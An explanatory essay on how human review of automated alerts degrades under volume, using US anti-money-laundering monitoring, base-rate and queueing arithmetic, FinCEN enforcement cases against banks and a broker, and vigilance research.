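# How human review of machine-generated alerts degrades at scale

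## How an alert passes from a machine to a person

Human review of machine-generated alerts lets people monitor more activity than they could read themselves. An automated system screens everything and flags a small part of it. Each flagged item is an *alert*, which a person then judges. Banks use this process to look for money laundering, and hospitals use it when software questions a drug order. Users of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email) encounter it when an agent asks permission to act. *Escalating* an item means passing it to a person, or to a more senior reviewer, instead of deciding it automatically.

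Human review of alerts is worthwhile only if the person's judgment adds something to the machine's, and that contribution tends to shrink as alerts multiply. Banking has the longest record of the problem. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later US statutes, financial institutions must monitor customers' transactions for signs of crime and file *suspicious activity reports* (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that also enforces the reporting law. The surrounding work is called anti-money-laundering (AML) compliance. By April 2026, thirty years after the SAR was introduced, institutions had filed more than 47 million, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

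### One alert, from the rule to the reader

A hypothetical customer, the owner of a small landscaping firm, deposits $9,400 in cash into the firm's account on a Monday, $9,600 on Wednesday and $9,300 on Friday. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting a larger sum to stay under that limit ("structuring") is a crime. To detect structuring, the bank's monitoring system has a rule that creates an alert when an account receives three or more cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 within a week, and these deposits trigger it. Other alerts come from statistical models that score each account and flag those above a threshold, and some small institutions still monitor by hand.

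FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), an official estimate of the paperwork that SARs cause, describes the fairly standard steps that follow. A first analyst opens the alert and sees the deposits, the rule they matched and some of the bank's information on the customer. At this stage, the analyst decides only whether the alert points to a real risk or is a false positive. If it is judged a false positive, the bank normally discounts it "with no further work performed", as the consulting firm PwC (2019) puts it in its outline of the process.

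If the deposits look odd enough, the bank turns the alert into a case. Someone gathers more information, such as the account's history and the source of the cash, and presents it to a more senior reviewer or, in some institutions, a committee, which decides whether to file a SAR. The test is whether the institution "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" wrongdoing, so nobody in the chain has to decide whether the landscaper is guilty. In the April 2026 revision of its filing instructions, FinCEN (2026) added that deposits at or near $10,000, the pattern that set off this alert, do not by themselves require a SAR; the institution needs some reason to think that the customer arranged them to avoid the cash report. The reviewer has to work out from the file whether the landscaper did that or simply has customers who pay in cash and goes to the bank three times a week.

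FinCEN estimates that evaluating a case takes 20 minutes and documenting why it did not merit a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes another 25. These estimates are uncertain. When the bureau reused its overall estimate of 1.98 hours per SAR in 2024, one commenter responded with a survey of 15 large banks that put the figure at 21.41 hours. According to FinCEN's *Supporting Statement*, the bureau kept its own figure because the survey covered only banks with at least $100 billion in assets and did not itemize the work in enough detail.

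FinCEN's *SAR Stats* (2014) lists five parts of a SAR: the subject, the suspicious activity, the institution where it took place, contact details for the filer, and a narrative. The narrative contains the reasoning and is usually short. About 44% of SARs filed in 2019 had narratives of half a page or less, and another 39% had narratives of no more than a page. The analyst and the investigator have roughly that much space to tell the government what they learned about the landscaper.

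The report then enters FinCEN's database, where most of its possible readers find it by searching. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 464 federal, state and local agencies with access to the bureau's search tool. Their staff ran 2.52 million searches that year, and federal partners with the data built into their own systems ran another 61.38 million. An investigator who searches typically already has a name and decides whether the SAR adds anything to an existing case. Other officials read new filings as they arrive. In 2014, about 94 review teams of investigators and prosecutors around the country went through more than 180,000 SARs in a single quarter. At that pace they would have covered about 720,000 a year, assuming no two teams read the same report, compared with the 1.64 million that institutions filed in 2013. If no team reads a SAR and no search returns it, the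 last person to read it may have been someone at the bank.

### How many reports there are

FinCEN received 1.3 million SARs in 2010 and 2.75 million in 2019. It reports 4.3, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 million for federal fiscal years 2022 to 2025, which run from October to September.

Forvis Mazars gives a higher count of 4.105 million SARs for calendar year 2025, a record and 7.99% more than in 2024. *More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026) explains that the lower count includes only original reports. It excludes continuing SARs, which institutions file about every 90 days while the suspicious activity goes on, as well as corrected and amended SARs. Continuing SARs make up roughly 15% of filings, and corrected and amended ones about 5% more. Butler estimates that together they add around 20% to the lower count.

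The arithmetic supports this. A quarter of fiscal 2025 fell in calendar 2024, when the lower series ran at about 3.8 million a year, so fiscal 2025 should contain about 4.03 million original reports. Adding a fifth gives 4.84 million, close to FinCEN's 4.8 million. Continuing reports account for most of that fifth. In 2019 there were 416,135 of them and 2,335,559 originals, and adding continuing reports in the same proportion would raise 4.03 million to about 4.75 million. The gap is also about a fifth for 2022, for which FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024) gives 4,367,197 filings and the industry site i-AML (2023) gives "more than 3.6 million". Butler is wrong, however, that every figure FinCEN has published leaves out continuing reports, because the 2019 total includes them.

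The gap between the two counts may now change. Under official guidance from October 2025, which the Federal Reserve also publishes, institutions do not have to conduct a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued. If banks respond by filing fewer continuing reports, FinCEN's total could fall while the lower count keeps rising.

Ten filers (six banks and four money services businesses) sent nearly half of the 2019 reports, while 56% of filing institutions sent fewer than ten each. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) puts the top ten's share at about 48%, so little has changed. An analyst at a community bank may see a case that warrants a suspicious activity report only every few weeks, and may know the customer by sight. Mass review happens at the largest institutions, and most of the evidence about it concerns them.

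### Why most alerts are false

Describing a system of this kind requires four quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all monitored items that are truly harmful or criminal. The *catch rate* is the share of those items that a detector or a reviewer stops or reports. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the detector flags or the reviewer stops. The *yield* is the share of reviewed items that lead to the next step, and it means little unless one knows whether that step is from alert to case, from case to SAR, or from SAR to an investigation. A bank can read its yields from its records, but it can only estimate the other three quantities because, for most customers, it never finds out whether their activity was criminal.

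Nobody knows the base rate of money laundering. Mehta, Musgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics*, describe illicit transactions as "often well below 0.1%" of financial activity, and published estimates are not much more precise. As an invented example in that range, suppose a bank monitors 10 million account-months (one account over one month) and 1 in 2,000 of them, or 5,000 in all, involves crime. Its detector flags 80% of the account-months that involve crime and 1% of the rest.

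The detector flags 4,000 of the 5,000 criminal account-months and 99,950 (1%) of the 9,995,000 harmless ones. The analysts therefore receive 103,950 alerts, of which 3.8% are true.

Nothing has gone wrong at this bank. Writing b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f).

Odds make the low result easier to understand. Before any alert, the odds that an account-month is criminal are 1 to 1,999. An alert multiplies those odds by c/f, here 80, and brings them to about 1 to 25. The alert adds a lot of information, but the analyst still sees about 25 harmless alerts for every true one. Catching every criminal at the same false-alarm rate would raise the share of true alerts only to 4.8%. To make half the alerts true at the current catch rate, the bank would need a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, twenty-five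 times lower than it is now.

A detector's test results are therefore a poor guide to the alerts it will produce unless the test data has a realistic base rate. Mehta and colleagues tried several classifiers on synthetic accounts, 20% of which were suspicious. Half the alerts from their best hybrid quantum model were genuine, with a false-alarm rate of 15%, which implies a catch rate of about 60%. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, the same catch and false-alarm rates would give one genuine alert in about 500. Mehta and colleagues warn that their numbers may not carry over to production systems, where suspicious accounts are far rarer.

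A bank that doesn't want 104,000 alerts can change the number by moving the threshold. The table continues the invented example, assuming that the detector scores every account-month, that the scores of harmless and criminal account-months form two bell curves of equal width, and that the curves are just far enough apart to give an 80% catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Criminal account-months missed |
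|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 29% | 2,500 | 59% | 3,546 |
| 0.1% | 53% | 12,700 | 21% | 2,345 |
| 1% | 80% | 104,000 | 3.8% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 94% | 504,000 | 0.9% | 319 |

A strict threshold gives analysts a short queue with a larger share of real cases, but it misses most of the crime. A loose threshold catches most of the crime but gives them a long queue of mostly false alerts, and the averages in the table understate how few of the extra alerts are real. Going from the third row to the fourth adds about 400,000 alerts, of which 681 are true, or roughly one in 590. An analyst reviewing only those extra alerts could go for weeks without finding a real case. The figures would differ for other detectors, but the tradeoff holds for any detector whose higher scores mean higher risk, and improving both columns at once requires a better detector.

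### Two filters in a row

The analysts act as a second filter after the detector. If they escalate 70% of the true alerts that reach them, 2,800 of the 4,000 criminal account-months that the detector flagged go forward. The detector and the analysts together therefore catch 2,800 out of 5,000, or 56%, which is the product of their catch rates, 80% and 70%. If the senior reviewer who reads the resulting cases has a catch rate of 90%, the whole chain catches about 50%. Each further check of this kind can only lower the catch rate or leave it unchanged, because a reviewer who sees only alerts cannot notice the 1,000 criminal account-months that the detector missed.

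The multiplication is correct only if the 70% is the analysts' catch rate on the alerts they actually receive. A rate from a training exercise, where the cases are cleaner and analysts have more time, would give the wrong product.

The second filter can remove false alarms. If the analysts wrongly escalate 5% of the harmless alerts, about 5,000, they pass on about 7,800 alerts in total. Of these, 36% are true, compared with 3.8% of the alerts the detector sent them. In exchange, the bank pays the analysts' wages and loses the 1,200 true alerts they closed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the analysts judge alerts, which depends in turn on how many each of them must clear in a day.

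Finding cases that the detector missed requires information from a source that bypasses it, such as a suspicious bank teller or a police request. For example, under section 314(a) of the US Patriot Act, investigators can have FinCEN ask institutions whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. FinCEN sent 1,065 of these requests in fiscal 2025, concerning 6,883 subjects, and received 64,259 positive responses. A positive response does not prove that the bank's monitoring had failed, since the bank may have already reported the customer. According to *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018), a Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence column by the AML consultant Joshua Fruth, the investigations that follow often reveal accounts that the bank had failed to detect or look into.

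### Where "90 to 95% false positives" comes from

People in the industry usually say that 90 to 95% of transaction monitoring alerts are false positives. The range was in circulation by February 2017, when *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post for the fraud-detection vendor DataVisor, credited it to a PwC report without giving the underlying measurement. In a 2010 survey by ACAMS, the professional association of AML specialists, fewer than 10% of alerts typically led to an investigation, according to a summary of ACAMS's *Global AML Insight Series Transaction Monitoring*. That means more than 90% did not, which is close to the range credited to PwC, but there is no evidence that PwC drew on the survey.

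Since then, others have repeated the figure in many variants, and most of them sell products or services meant to reduce it. Fruth wrote in a 2018 column, without citing a source, that over 95% of alerts are closed at first review and about 98% never become a SAR. Capgemini's 2023 benchmark of banks found an average of 92%, and the share of alerts ending in a SAR differed widely between banks. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* attributes "more than 90%" to McKinsey and 85 to 90% to the research firm Everest Group, whose *Modernizing Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Transaction Monitoring (TM) Systems* (2025) surveyed 50 of the largest banks. A PwC manager told the AI research company Emerj that one bank's figure was over 99%. Academic writing repeats the figure too. Mehta and colleagues call "more than 95%" an industry estimate in their abstract, drawing on a literature review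 and a vendor's survey, but state it as fact in their conclusion.

The best check is a count in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. Nineteen members of the institute, a trade group of large US banks, reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing over 640,000 SARs, a ratio of 4%. The banks have an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome, but unlike the other figures, these are totals from their own operations. The ratio is still not the exact share of alerts that led to a SAR. The alerts concerned only money laundering, while the SARs included fraud reports that may have begun elsewhere, which would make 4% too high. Several alerts can also lead to one SAR, which would make it too low.

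In the same study, thirteen banks filed SARs on an average of 42% of the alerts they had turned into cases. If that rate held across the group, the 4% of alerts that led to SARs came from about 9.5% that became cases, and analysts closed the remaining 90% or so at the first review. "90 to 95%" is therefore a fair description of how often large US banks close an alert without reporting it, with the lower end fitting the first review and the upper end fitting the whole process. Some of the disagreement between sources probably arises because writers don't specify which they mean.

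Almost nothing supports reading the figure as the share of alerts raised on innocent customers. In these surveys, "false positive" means that someone closed the alert, and the bank does no further work that might show the decision to be mistaken. In the invented example, the analysts close 96,150 of the 103,950 alerts, so the bank would report a false-positive share of 92.5%. The real share is 96.2%, because the bank's figure counts the 1,200 criminal account-months that the analysts let go as false positives and the roughly 5,000 harmless ones they escalated as true positives. Despite the similar name, the industry's figure is also not a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless account-months that trigger an alert and is 1% for this detector.

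### When review is only nominal

A sound detector and competent analysts should produce a high closure rate when the base rate is low, but analysts who have stopped judging could produce one too. Review is *nominal* when it formally takes place but its decisions hardly depend on whether the item is bad. A nominal reviewer therefore escalates bad alerts about as often as harmless ones. The competent analysts in the example escalate 70% of bad alerts and 5% of harmless ones, and that difference is what makes their review useful to the bank.

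Review can be nominal regardless of how much effort reviewers make or how strict they are. A reviewer who closes every alert is doing nominal review, despite being right 96% of the time. So is one who escalates every alert, which only passes the work to someone else. Even a reviewer who spends half an hour on each alert and writes a careful note is doing nominal review if the note would have been the same for a money launderer and a legitimate business. Most real cases will fall somewhere between nominal review and good judgment, so the term describes one end of a scale.

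Suppose the bank replaces its analysts with people who escalate 7.5% of alerts at random. They still escalate 7,800 alerts and close 96,150. But they escalate only about 300 of the 4,000 true alerts in the queue, compared with 2,800 before, and the combined catch rate of detector and reviewers drops from 56% to 6%. A manager who tracks how many alerts come in, how many the team closes and what share it escalates would see no change.

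## What happens when alerts outnumber the reviewers

The review workload is the number of alerts multiplied by the minutes each one takes. In the invented example, the detector sends the analysts 103,950 alerts. If these arrive over one year and each takes 20 minutes, the bank needs 34,650 hours of review. The 20 minutes is FinCEN's estimate for evaluating a case, and may be generous for a first look. An analyst who spends 1,500 hours a year on alerts, after leave, training and meetings, can review 4,500 of them, so the bank needs about 23 analysts.

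If it has only 10 analysts, they can read 45,000 alerts a year, or 43%. The other 59,000 join a backlog, which grows by that number every year if nothing changes. If the analysts take alerts in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of the first month waits about 40 days, and one that arrives at the end of the first year waits almost 16 months. US institutions generally have 30 days to file a SAR after detecting the facts that call for it.

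Even a staff with exactly enough time for the average workload would fall behind, because alerts arrive unevenly and analysts cannot save spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one worker and random arrivals, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the worker is busy. At 80% the wait is four times the handling time, at 95% it is nineteen times, and at 100% it has no limit. A team sharing one queue has shorter waits, but they also grow without limit as its spare time runs out.

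The effect of a reviewer shortage on the catch rate depends on which alerts go unread. The table assumes that analysts with 20 minutes per alert still escalate 70% of the true alerts they read, and that the detector's scores follow the bell curves described earlier.

| Staff and method | True alerts read | Combined catch rate of detector and analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 23 analysts read everything | 4,000 | 56% |
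| 10 analysts read the 45,000 alerts with the highest scores | 3,500 | 49% |
| 10 analysts read 45,000 alerts at random | 1,730 | 24% |

The 10 analysts could also read every alert if they spent just under nine minutes on each. They would escalate more true alerts this way than by reading a random selection if they caught more than 30% of them, and more than by reading the highest-scoring alerts if they caught more than 61%.

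This bank misses little by reading only the highest-scoring alerts because its detector ranks accounts well. Just below the cutoff, only about one alert in 70 is true. A real bank doesn't know how well its detector ranks accounts, and it has to sample the alerts below the cutoff to find out.

A bank that is short of analysts can hire more. Otherwise it can cap or filter the alerts, shorten each review, leave alerts waiting in the queue, or record reviews that nobody carried out. FinCEN's enforcement orders contain examples of each.

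### Capping alerts at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, sampled its unread items for about five years and stopped because of the results. This comes from FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and a statement of facts that the bank's parent, U.S. Bancorp, accepted as accurate in a 2018 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

In April 2004 the bank began monitoring transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace. One part of the program scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank followed the vendor's recommendation and set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of an alert for every transaction above a given score. The quota was 1,500 in 2004 and 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown.

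In internal memos, staff usually justified the cuts by arguing that investigators should focus on the program's other part, a set of rules more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank had only 22 of these rules, and it capped the six that produced the most alerts. It used a process it called "triage" for several rules on wire transfers. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, triggered wire alerts, but investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

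Another setting blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after an alert, no matter how suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. A limited review of three rules in 2013 concluded that this setting had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth pursuing.

For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. If 30 of them had worked only on wire alerts in June 2013, at 20 minutes per alert, they could have read about 11,000 of the 57,000. In a 2005 document, staff had already described the limits on alerts as increasingly based on staffing levels and called this a "risk item".

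In December 2009 the bank's AML officer warned the chief compliance officer that SAR filings were on course to be 47% higher than in 2007 and law enforcement inquiries 123% higher, while staffing had risen by 15.6%. The officer wrote that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. After a second memo the following April, the bank added two investigators. That July, employees proposed creating an alert whenever the bank received a subpoena or similar legal demand about a customer, and expected about 340 of these alerts a month. The AML officer replied that this was not practical "UNTIL the staff is there to work them".

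The strongest evidence that the caps were too low came from the bank's own below-threshold tests. Each month, staff gave investigators a small sample of items that had missed the alert threshold by less than 10%. By October 2009, 17 of the 47 items tested (36%) had led to a SAR, though the AML officer's memo gives the rate as 26%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that the rates over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested. FinCEN gives the overall average as 50%.

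Large banks file about four SARs for every 100 alerts, by the Bank Policy Institute's count. U.S. Bank filed SARs on about half of the items it sampled below its threshold, more than ten times that rate, although it had decided not to read items in that range. By the bank's own standards, the threshold was too high.

The committee that set the alert thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to read the additional alerts. In April 2012 the bank instead stopped testing for activity below the thresholds. According to the committee's minutes, the reason was that most of the customers caught by the tests would eventually cross a threshold anyway, but fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind this argument.

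According to the statement of facts, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask to see them.

A new AML officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the quota of 500 scored alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The caps on the rules remained until 2014. Anyone who saw only the new settings would have seen a bank that flagged everything above a certain level of risk, but no sign that staff size had determined that level.

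The bank later reviewed several six-month periods and filed 1,528 late SARs, covering more than $318 million, on alerts that its caps had suppressed. All the look-backs together, which also covered other failures such as unmonitored money transfers, produced more than 24,000 alerts and 2,121 SARs, a yield of about 9%, far below the 50% in the tests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because several alerts can lead to one SAR and many of the alerts had nothing to do with the caps. Still, the difference suggests that the 50% applied to items just below the threshold for a few rules, and that the rest of the unread material was less likely to warrant a SAR.

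FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million. U.S. Bancorp agreed to forfeit $528 million in its settlement with the Justice Department, and that payment counted towards FinCEN's penalty.

### Other ways to keep the count down

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) found that Wachovia had adjusted its monitoring of foreign banks' accounts to cap alerts at about 300 a month, the number its staff could handle. Wachovia neither admitted nor denied the findings. The foreign banks sent more than six million wire transfers a month. After Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the number of alerts on these transfers fluctuated and at times exceeded 500.

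The 300 alerts a month each covered 1,400 transactions on average, and some covered as many as 30,000. A month's alerts contained about 420,000 transactions. The unit that monitored them had started in 2005 with as few as three people. A bank that bundles transactions this way can keep the number of alerts constant while the work behind each one grows, so a staffing plan based on the number of alerts will be wrong.

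US regulators have long objected to caps of this kind. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of their joint manual for bank examiners from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), states that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" allows staffing to play some part. Every bank has to set a threshold, and even the well-staffed bank in the example leaves 1,000 criminal account-months below it. U.S. Bank's mistake was to let staffing determine its alert volume after its own tests had shown what it was missing.

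Banks can also avoid alerts by not adding the rules that would produce them. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes this happening at TD Bank, which admitted only the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department and neither admitted nor denied the rest. In 2018 the bank's auditors found that its monitoring rules did not cover every country it considered high-risk. When senior managers met to discuss updates, they approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. Staff could therefore take countries off the list but not add any.

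A later review of the rules on cash machine withdrawals found that adding all the high-risk countries would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. In 2020 the bank also dropped a plan to include payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, in some of its terrorist financing rules, because including them would have created too many alerts. Alerts prevented this way never appear in a bank's backlog, and below-threshold tests of the existing rules would not find them either.

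### Hurried reviews and long queues

Wachovia also had a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions, which one of its units cleared in 2008. The unit closed each alert once the bank had filed the routine report on cash transactions above $10,000, and referred none for further review. Reviewers later checked 100 of these alerts and found that 85 showed signs of suspicious activity and should have been referred.

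If the sample was representative, the unit wrongly closed more than 4,000 alerts. The routine report depends on the amount of cash, not on whether the deposit looks criminal, so the unit's decisions had little to do with the purpose of the alerts. The review was nominal, but the bank's figures would have shown that the backlog was eliminated. FinCEN concluded that the bank had cared more about clearing alerts than about finding suspicious activity.

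TD Bank struggled with a backlog of alerts for several years. In 2018 the backlog exceeded 70,000, and the bank handled fewer than 60% of alerts within its own time limits. A manager noted that year that the bank "won't hire" more staff for the team. In 2019 a senior executive called the situation "really concerning", and the bank's global head of anti-money laundering proposed, among other things, looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

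The bank had brought in contractors in 2018, but thousands of alerts still waited for almost a year. Its own AML employees described the contractors' work as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent" and complained that it created more confusion for the permanent staff. A bank that counts a contractor's hour as equal to an experienced analyst's will therefore overestimate how many alerts it can review. The backlog came down in 2020, after the bank hired more full-time staff, paid overtime and improved its procedures.

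Working through the alerts created another backlog, of accounts waiting to be closed. The bank no longer wanted some of the customers, but until about the summer of 2019 only one member of the team responsible reviewed requests to close retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion. Analysts had already read the alerts and reached a decision, but the customers could keep moving money until somebody carried it out.

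A bank can let alerts wait because it usually reviews transactions after they have gone through. When a pharmacist has to approve a drug order, or a person has to give an AI agent permission to continue, the work stops until they respond. This makes a backlog harder to ignore, but it also puts reviewers under more pressure to approve quickly.

FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, the largest penalty it had imposed on a bank, and found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. Much of the case concerned transactions that the bank did not monitor at all, so these sums don't measure the effect of the alert backlog.

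### Reviews that existed only on paper

Canaccord Genuity, a New York securities firm, was one of the most active US traders in "penny stocks", the shares of very small companies that trade for a few dollars or less. Fraudsters often buy such shares, promote them with misleading claims and sell once the price rises, a scheme known as a pump and dump. Between 2018 and 2022 the firm executed almost $70 billion in trades in stocks priced below $5. Its main defence was a set of automatic reports, each listing trades that showed a particular warning sign. The firm admitted the facts in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (March 2026).

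Until late 2021, four employees, all of whom had other duties, had to review more than 100 different reports, many of them daily. Some of the reports contained thousands or millions of lines a year. The reports on low-priced shares, thinly traded shares, pump-and-dump schemes, self-trading and wash sales (trades that look like sales but don't change who owns the shares) all went unread for between several months and four years.

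The report on low-priced shares could have 50,000 lines in a day. At one second per line, reading it would have taken almost 14 hours. The employee responsible filtered it to show only trades of more than a million shares that also made up more than half of the stock's trading volume that day, and conceded that this was to "manage" the workload. The employee knew that the data sometimes lacked the daily volume needed for the second condition.

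Another employee, in the first weeks of the job and with no guidance from a supervisor, used trial and error to choose "arbitrary numbers" for the report on thinly traded shares. The report on wash sales often exceeded 50 pages a day. One of the people responsible for it stopped reading it because they had never understood what management wanted them to look for and had concluded that reading 53 pages a day was impossible.

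In late 2020 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US securities firms, began asking for evidence that Canaccord had reviewed these reports. One employee falsified nearly 400 documents to show that the reviews had taken place. A second employee also falsified review records and backdated some of the firm's policies. Canaccord later fired both.

Many of the reports had not led to a single escalation in several years, and neither of the two managers in charge asked why. A report produces no escalations if it contains nothing suspicious or if nobody opens it, so the managers would have had to check the work to tell which was the case. The firm's annual independent test of its AML program also failed to identify the problems with the reports.

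During this time, Canaccord traded Oncology Pharma, a stock that rose from $0.42 to $50 in less than two months in early 2021. Two promoters later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The firm handled nearly $100 million in suspicious transactions in the stock and did not report them in time. According to the first results of a look-back, the firm failed to file at least 160 SARs. FinCEN imposed an $80 million penalty, which includes $40 million the firm agreed to pay two other regulators.

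Canaccord had problems that more staff would not have solved. The four employees had no previous AML experience, the advertisements for the three junior jobs had not mentioned AML, and the firm offered no formal AML training until November 2021. The firm also sometimes failed to act when the review worked. In August 2019 the head of trading compliance recommended filing a SAR on Blue Eagle Lithium, a stock that had appeared in the pump-and-dump report, but the firm never filed one.

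### How far the cases apply to other institutions

The orders support much of the objection that these cases are about managers who refused to pay for staff and reveal little about human review. U.S. Bank kept its caps because they allowed it to employ fewer people, and its chief compliance officer had references to them removed from a presentation to the chief executive. TD Bank's two most senior AML officials listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments. FinCEN attributed Canaccord's violations to a failure to devote enough resources to compliance.

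The legal finding that the institutions acted "willfully" doesn't by itself show intent. In civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act, the term includes recklessness and deliberate ignorance, and the government doesn't have to prove that anyone knew they were breaking the law. The evidence of intent is in the memos and altered records, and it is much stronger for U.S. Bank than for Wachovia.

Bad motives explain why these institutions stayed short of staff for so long, but shortages can also arise without them. A bank with enough analysts can fall behind when it buys a competitor, launches a new payment service or installs a detector that covers more transactions. When TD Bank compared its old monitoring system with a planned replacement in 2023 and 2024, it estimated that the projected volume would require almost three times as many AML staff. An honest bank in that position would hire people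 or tell its regulator about the gap. Until the new staff arrived, it would still have to decide which alerts to leave unread or how much to shorten each review.

The objection about selection is harder to answer, because regulators bring major cases against institutions whose failures were serious and long-lasting. The orders therefore cannot be used to estimate how common overload is or how severe it is at a typical bank. They are also a poor source on reviewers who had enough time, whose attention may fail for other reasons.

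The enforcement record also leaves out institutions whose problems no one has discovered, so a clean record is weak evidence that a bank's reviewers are keeping up. U.S. Bank gave the OCC documents in 2008 and 2010 that contained monthly alert targets and results from the below-threshold tests, but its officials did not disclose that the limits were based on staffing. The caps on its rules lasted until 2014.

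There is little direct evidence about ordinary institutions. The NewsLINK Group (2022), a trade publisher, lists backlogs of alerts and cases among the common deficiencies that regulators had found in recent examinations, but it gives no count. In its examiners' manual, FFIEC asks for "adequate" staff given a bank's risks and transaction volume, but doesn't specify a number.

The Bank Policy Institute's 19 banks reported reviewing 16 million alerts in 2017. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 5.3 million hours, or about 3,600 analysts. That is an average of 187 per bank, roughly six times as many as U.S. Bank had in 2012. With that many analysts, the banks may have reviewed the alerts thoroughly, but they could have reported the same total with a tenth as many analysts spending about two minutes on each alert.

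## How attention changes when most alerts are false

Analysts may judge the thousandth alert less accurately than the first, even when there are enough of them to clear the queue. Psychologists have studied how people watch for rare signals since the 1940s, and the share people detect often falls as the task goes on or the signals become rarer. This decline has several possible causes, and a manager who addresses the wrong one may pay for training that doesn't help or send the next reviewer thousands of harmless cases.

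### Ability and readiness to say "bad"

A falling catch rate doesn't show whether reviewers have stopped recognizing bad items or have become reluctant to report them. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) makes this criticism of much research on attention. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is. Impressions from harmless items form one bell curve, and those from bad items form another, higher on the scale, that overlaps the first.

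*Sensitivity*, or d′, is how well the reviewer can tell bad items from harmless ones. It is measured as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion* is how bad an item must look before the reviewer calls it bad. It works like the detector's alert threshold, except that it is in the reviewer's head rather than in a settings file.

If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, then

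d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The analysts in the invented example catch 70% of the true alerts and wrongly escalate 5% of the harmless ones, so their d′ is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17. Suppose that after months of mostly false alerts they want stronger evidence before escalating, and their false-alarm rate falls to 1%. If their d′ stays at 2.17, meaning they can distinguish true alerts from harmless ones as well as before, their catch rate falls to 44% and they close 2,250 of the 4,000 true alerts instead of 1,200.

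The catch rate could also fall to 44% because the analysts' ability declined, or because they closed three alerts in eight without reading them. The table compares these possibilities.

| Analysts | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts escalated | Share of escalated alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 70% | 5% | 7,800 | 36% |
| Stricter criterion | 44% | 1% | 2,750 | 64% |
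| Lower sensitivity (d′ of 1.5) | 44% | 5% | 6,750 | 26% |
| Three in eight alerts unread | 44% | 3.1% | 4,900 | 36% |

The bank would probably be pleased with the stricter analysts. They send fewer cases to the senior reviewers, and most of those cases are good, so a larger share of cases leads to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank's figures don't include the extra true alerts that these analysts wrongly close.

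Analysts who have come to require too much evidence before escalating need a reason to escalate more, such as a clearer statement of the consequences of a missed case. More training in recognizing money laundering would not help them. Analysts who have become worse at telling real cases from harmless alerts need better information, training or more time. If their manager just pressed them to escalate more until they caught 70% of real cases again, they would also pass on almost 17,000 harmless alerts, compared with 5,000 before. Analysts who close alerts without reading them may need breaks or shorter sessions.

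### Watching for a long time

In 1943, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Mackworth devised a test in which people watched a clock-like dial and reported when its hand made an occasional double step. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* (2022) notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive.

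Detection had clearly declined after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the next 75 years of research, much of it aimed at determining whether a change in sensitivity or in the criterion caused the decline.

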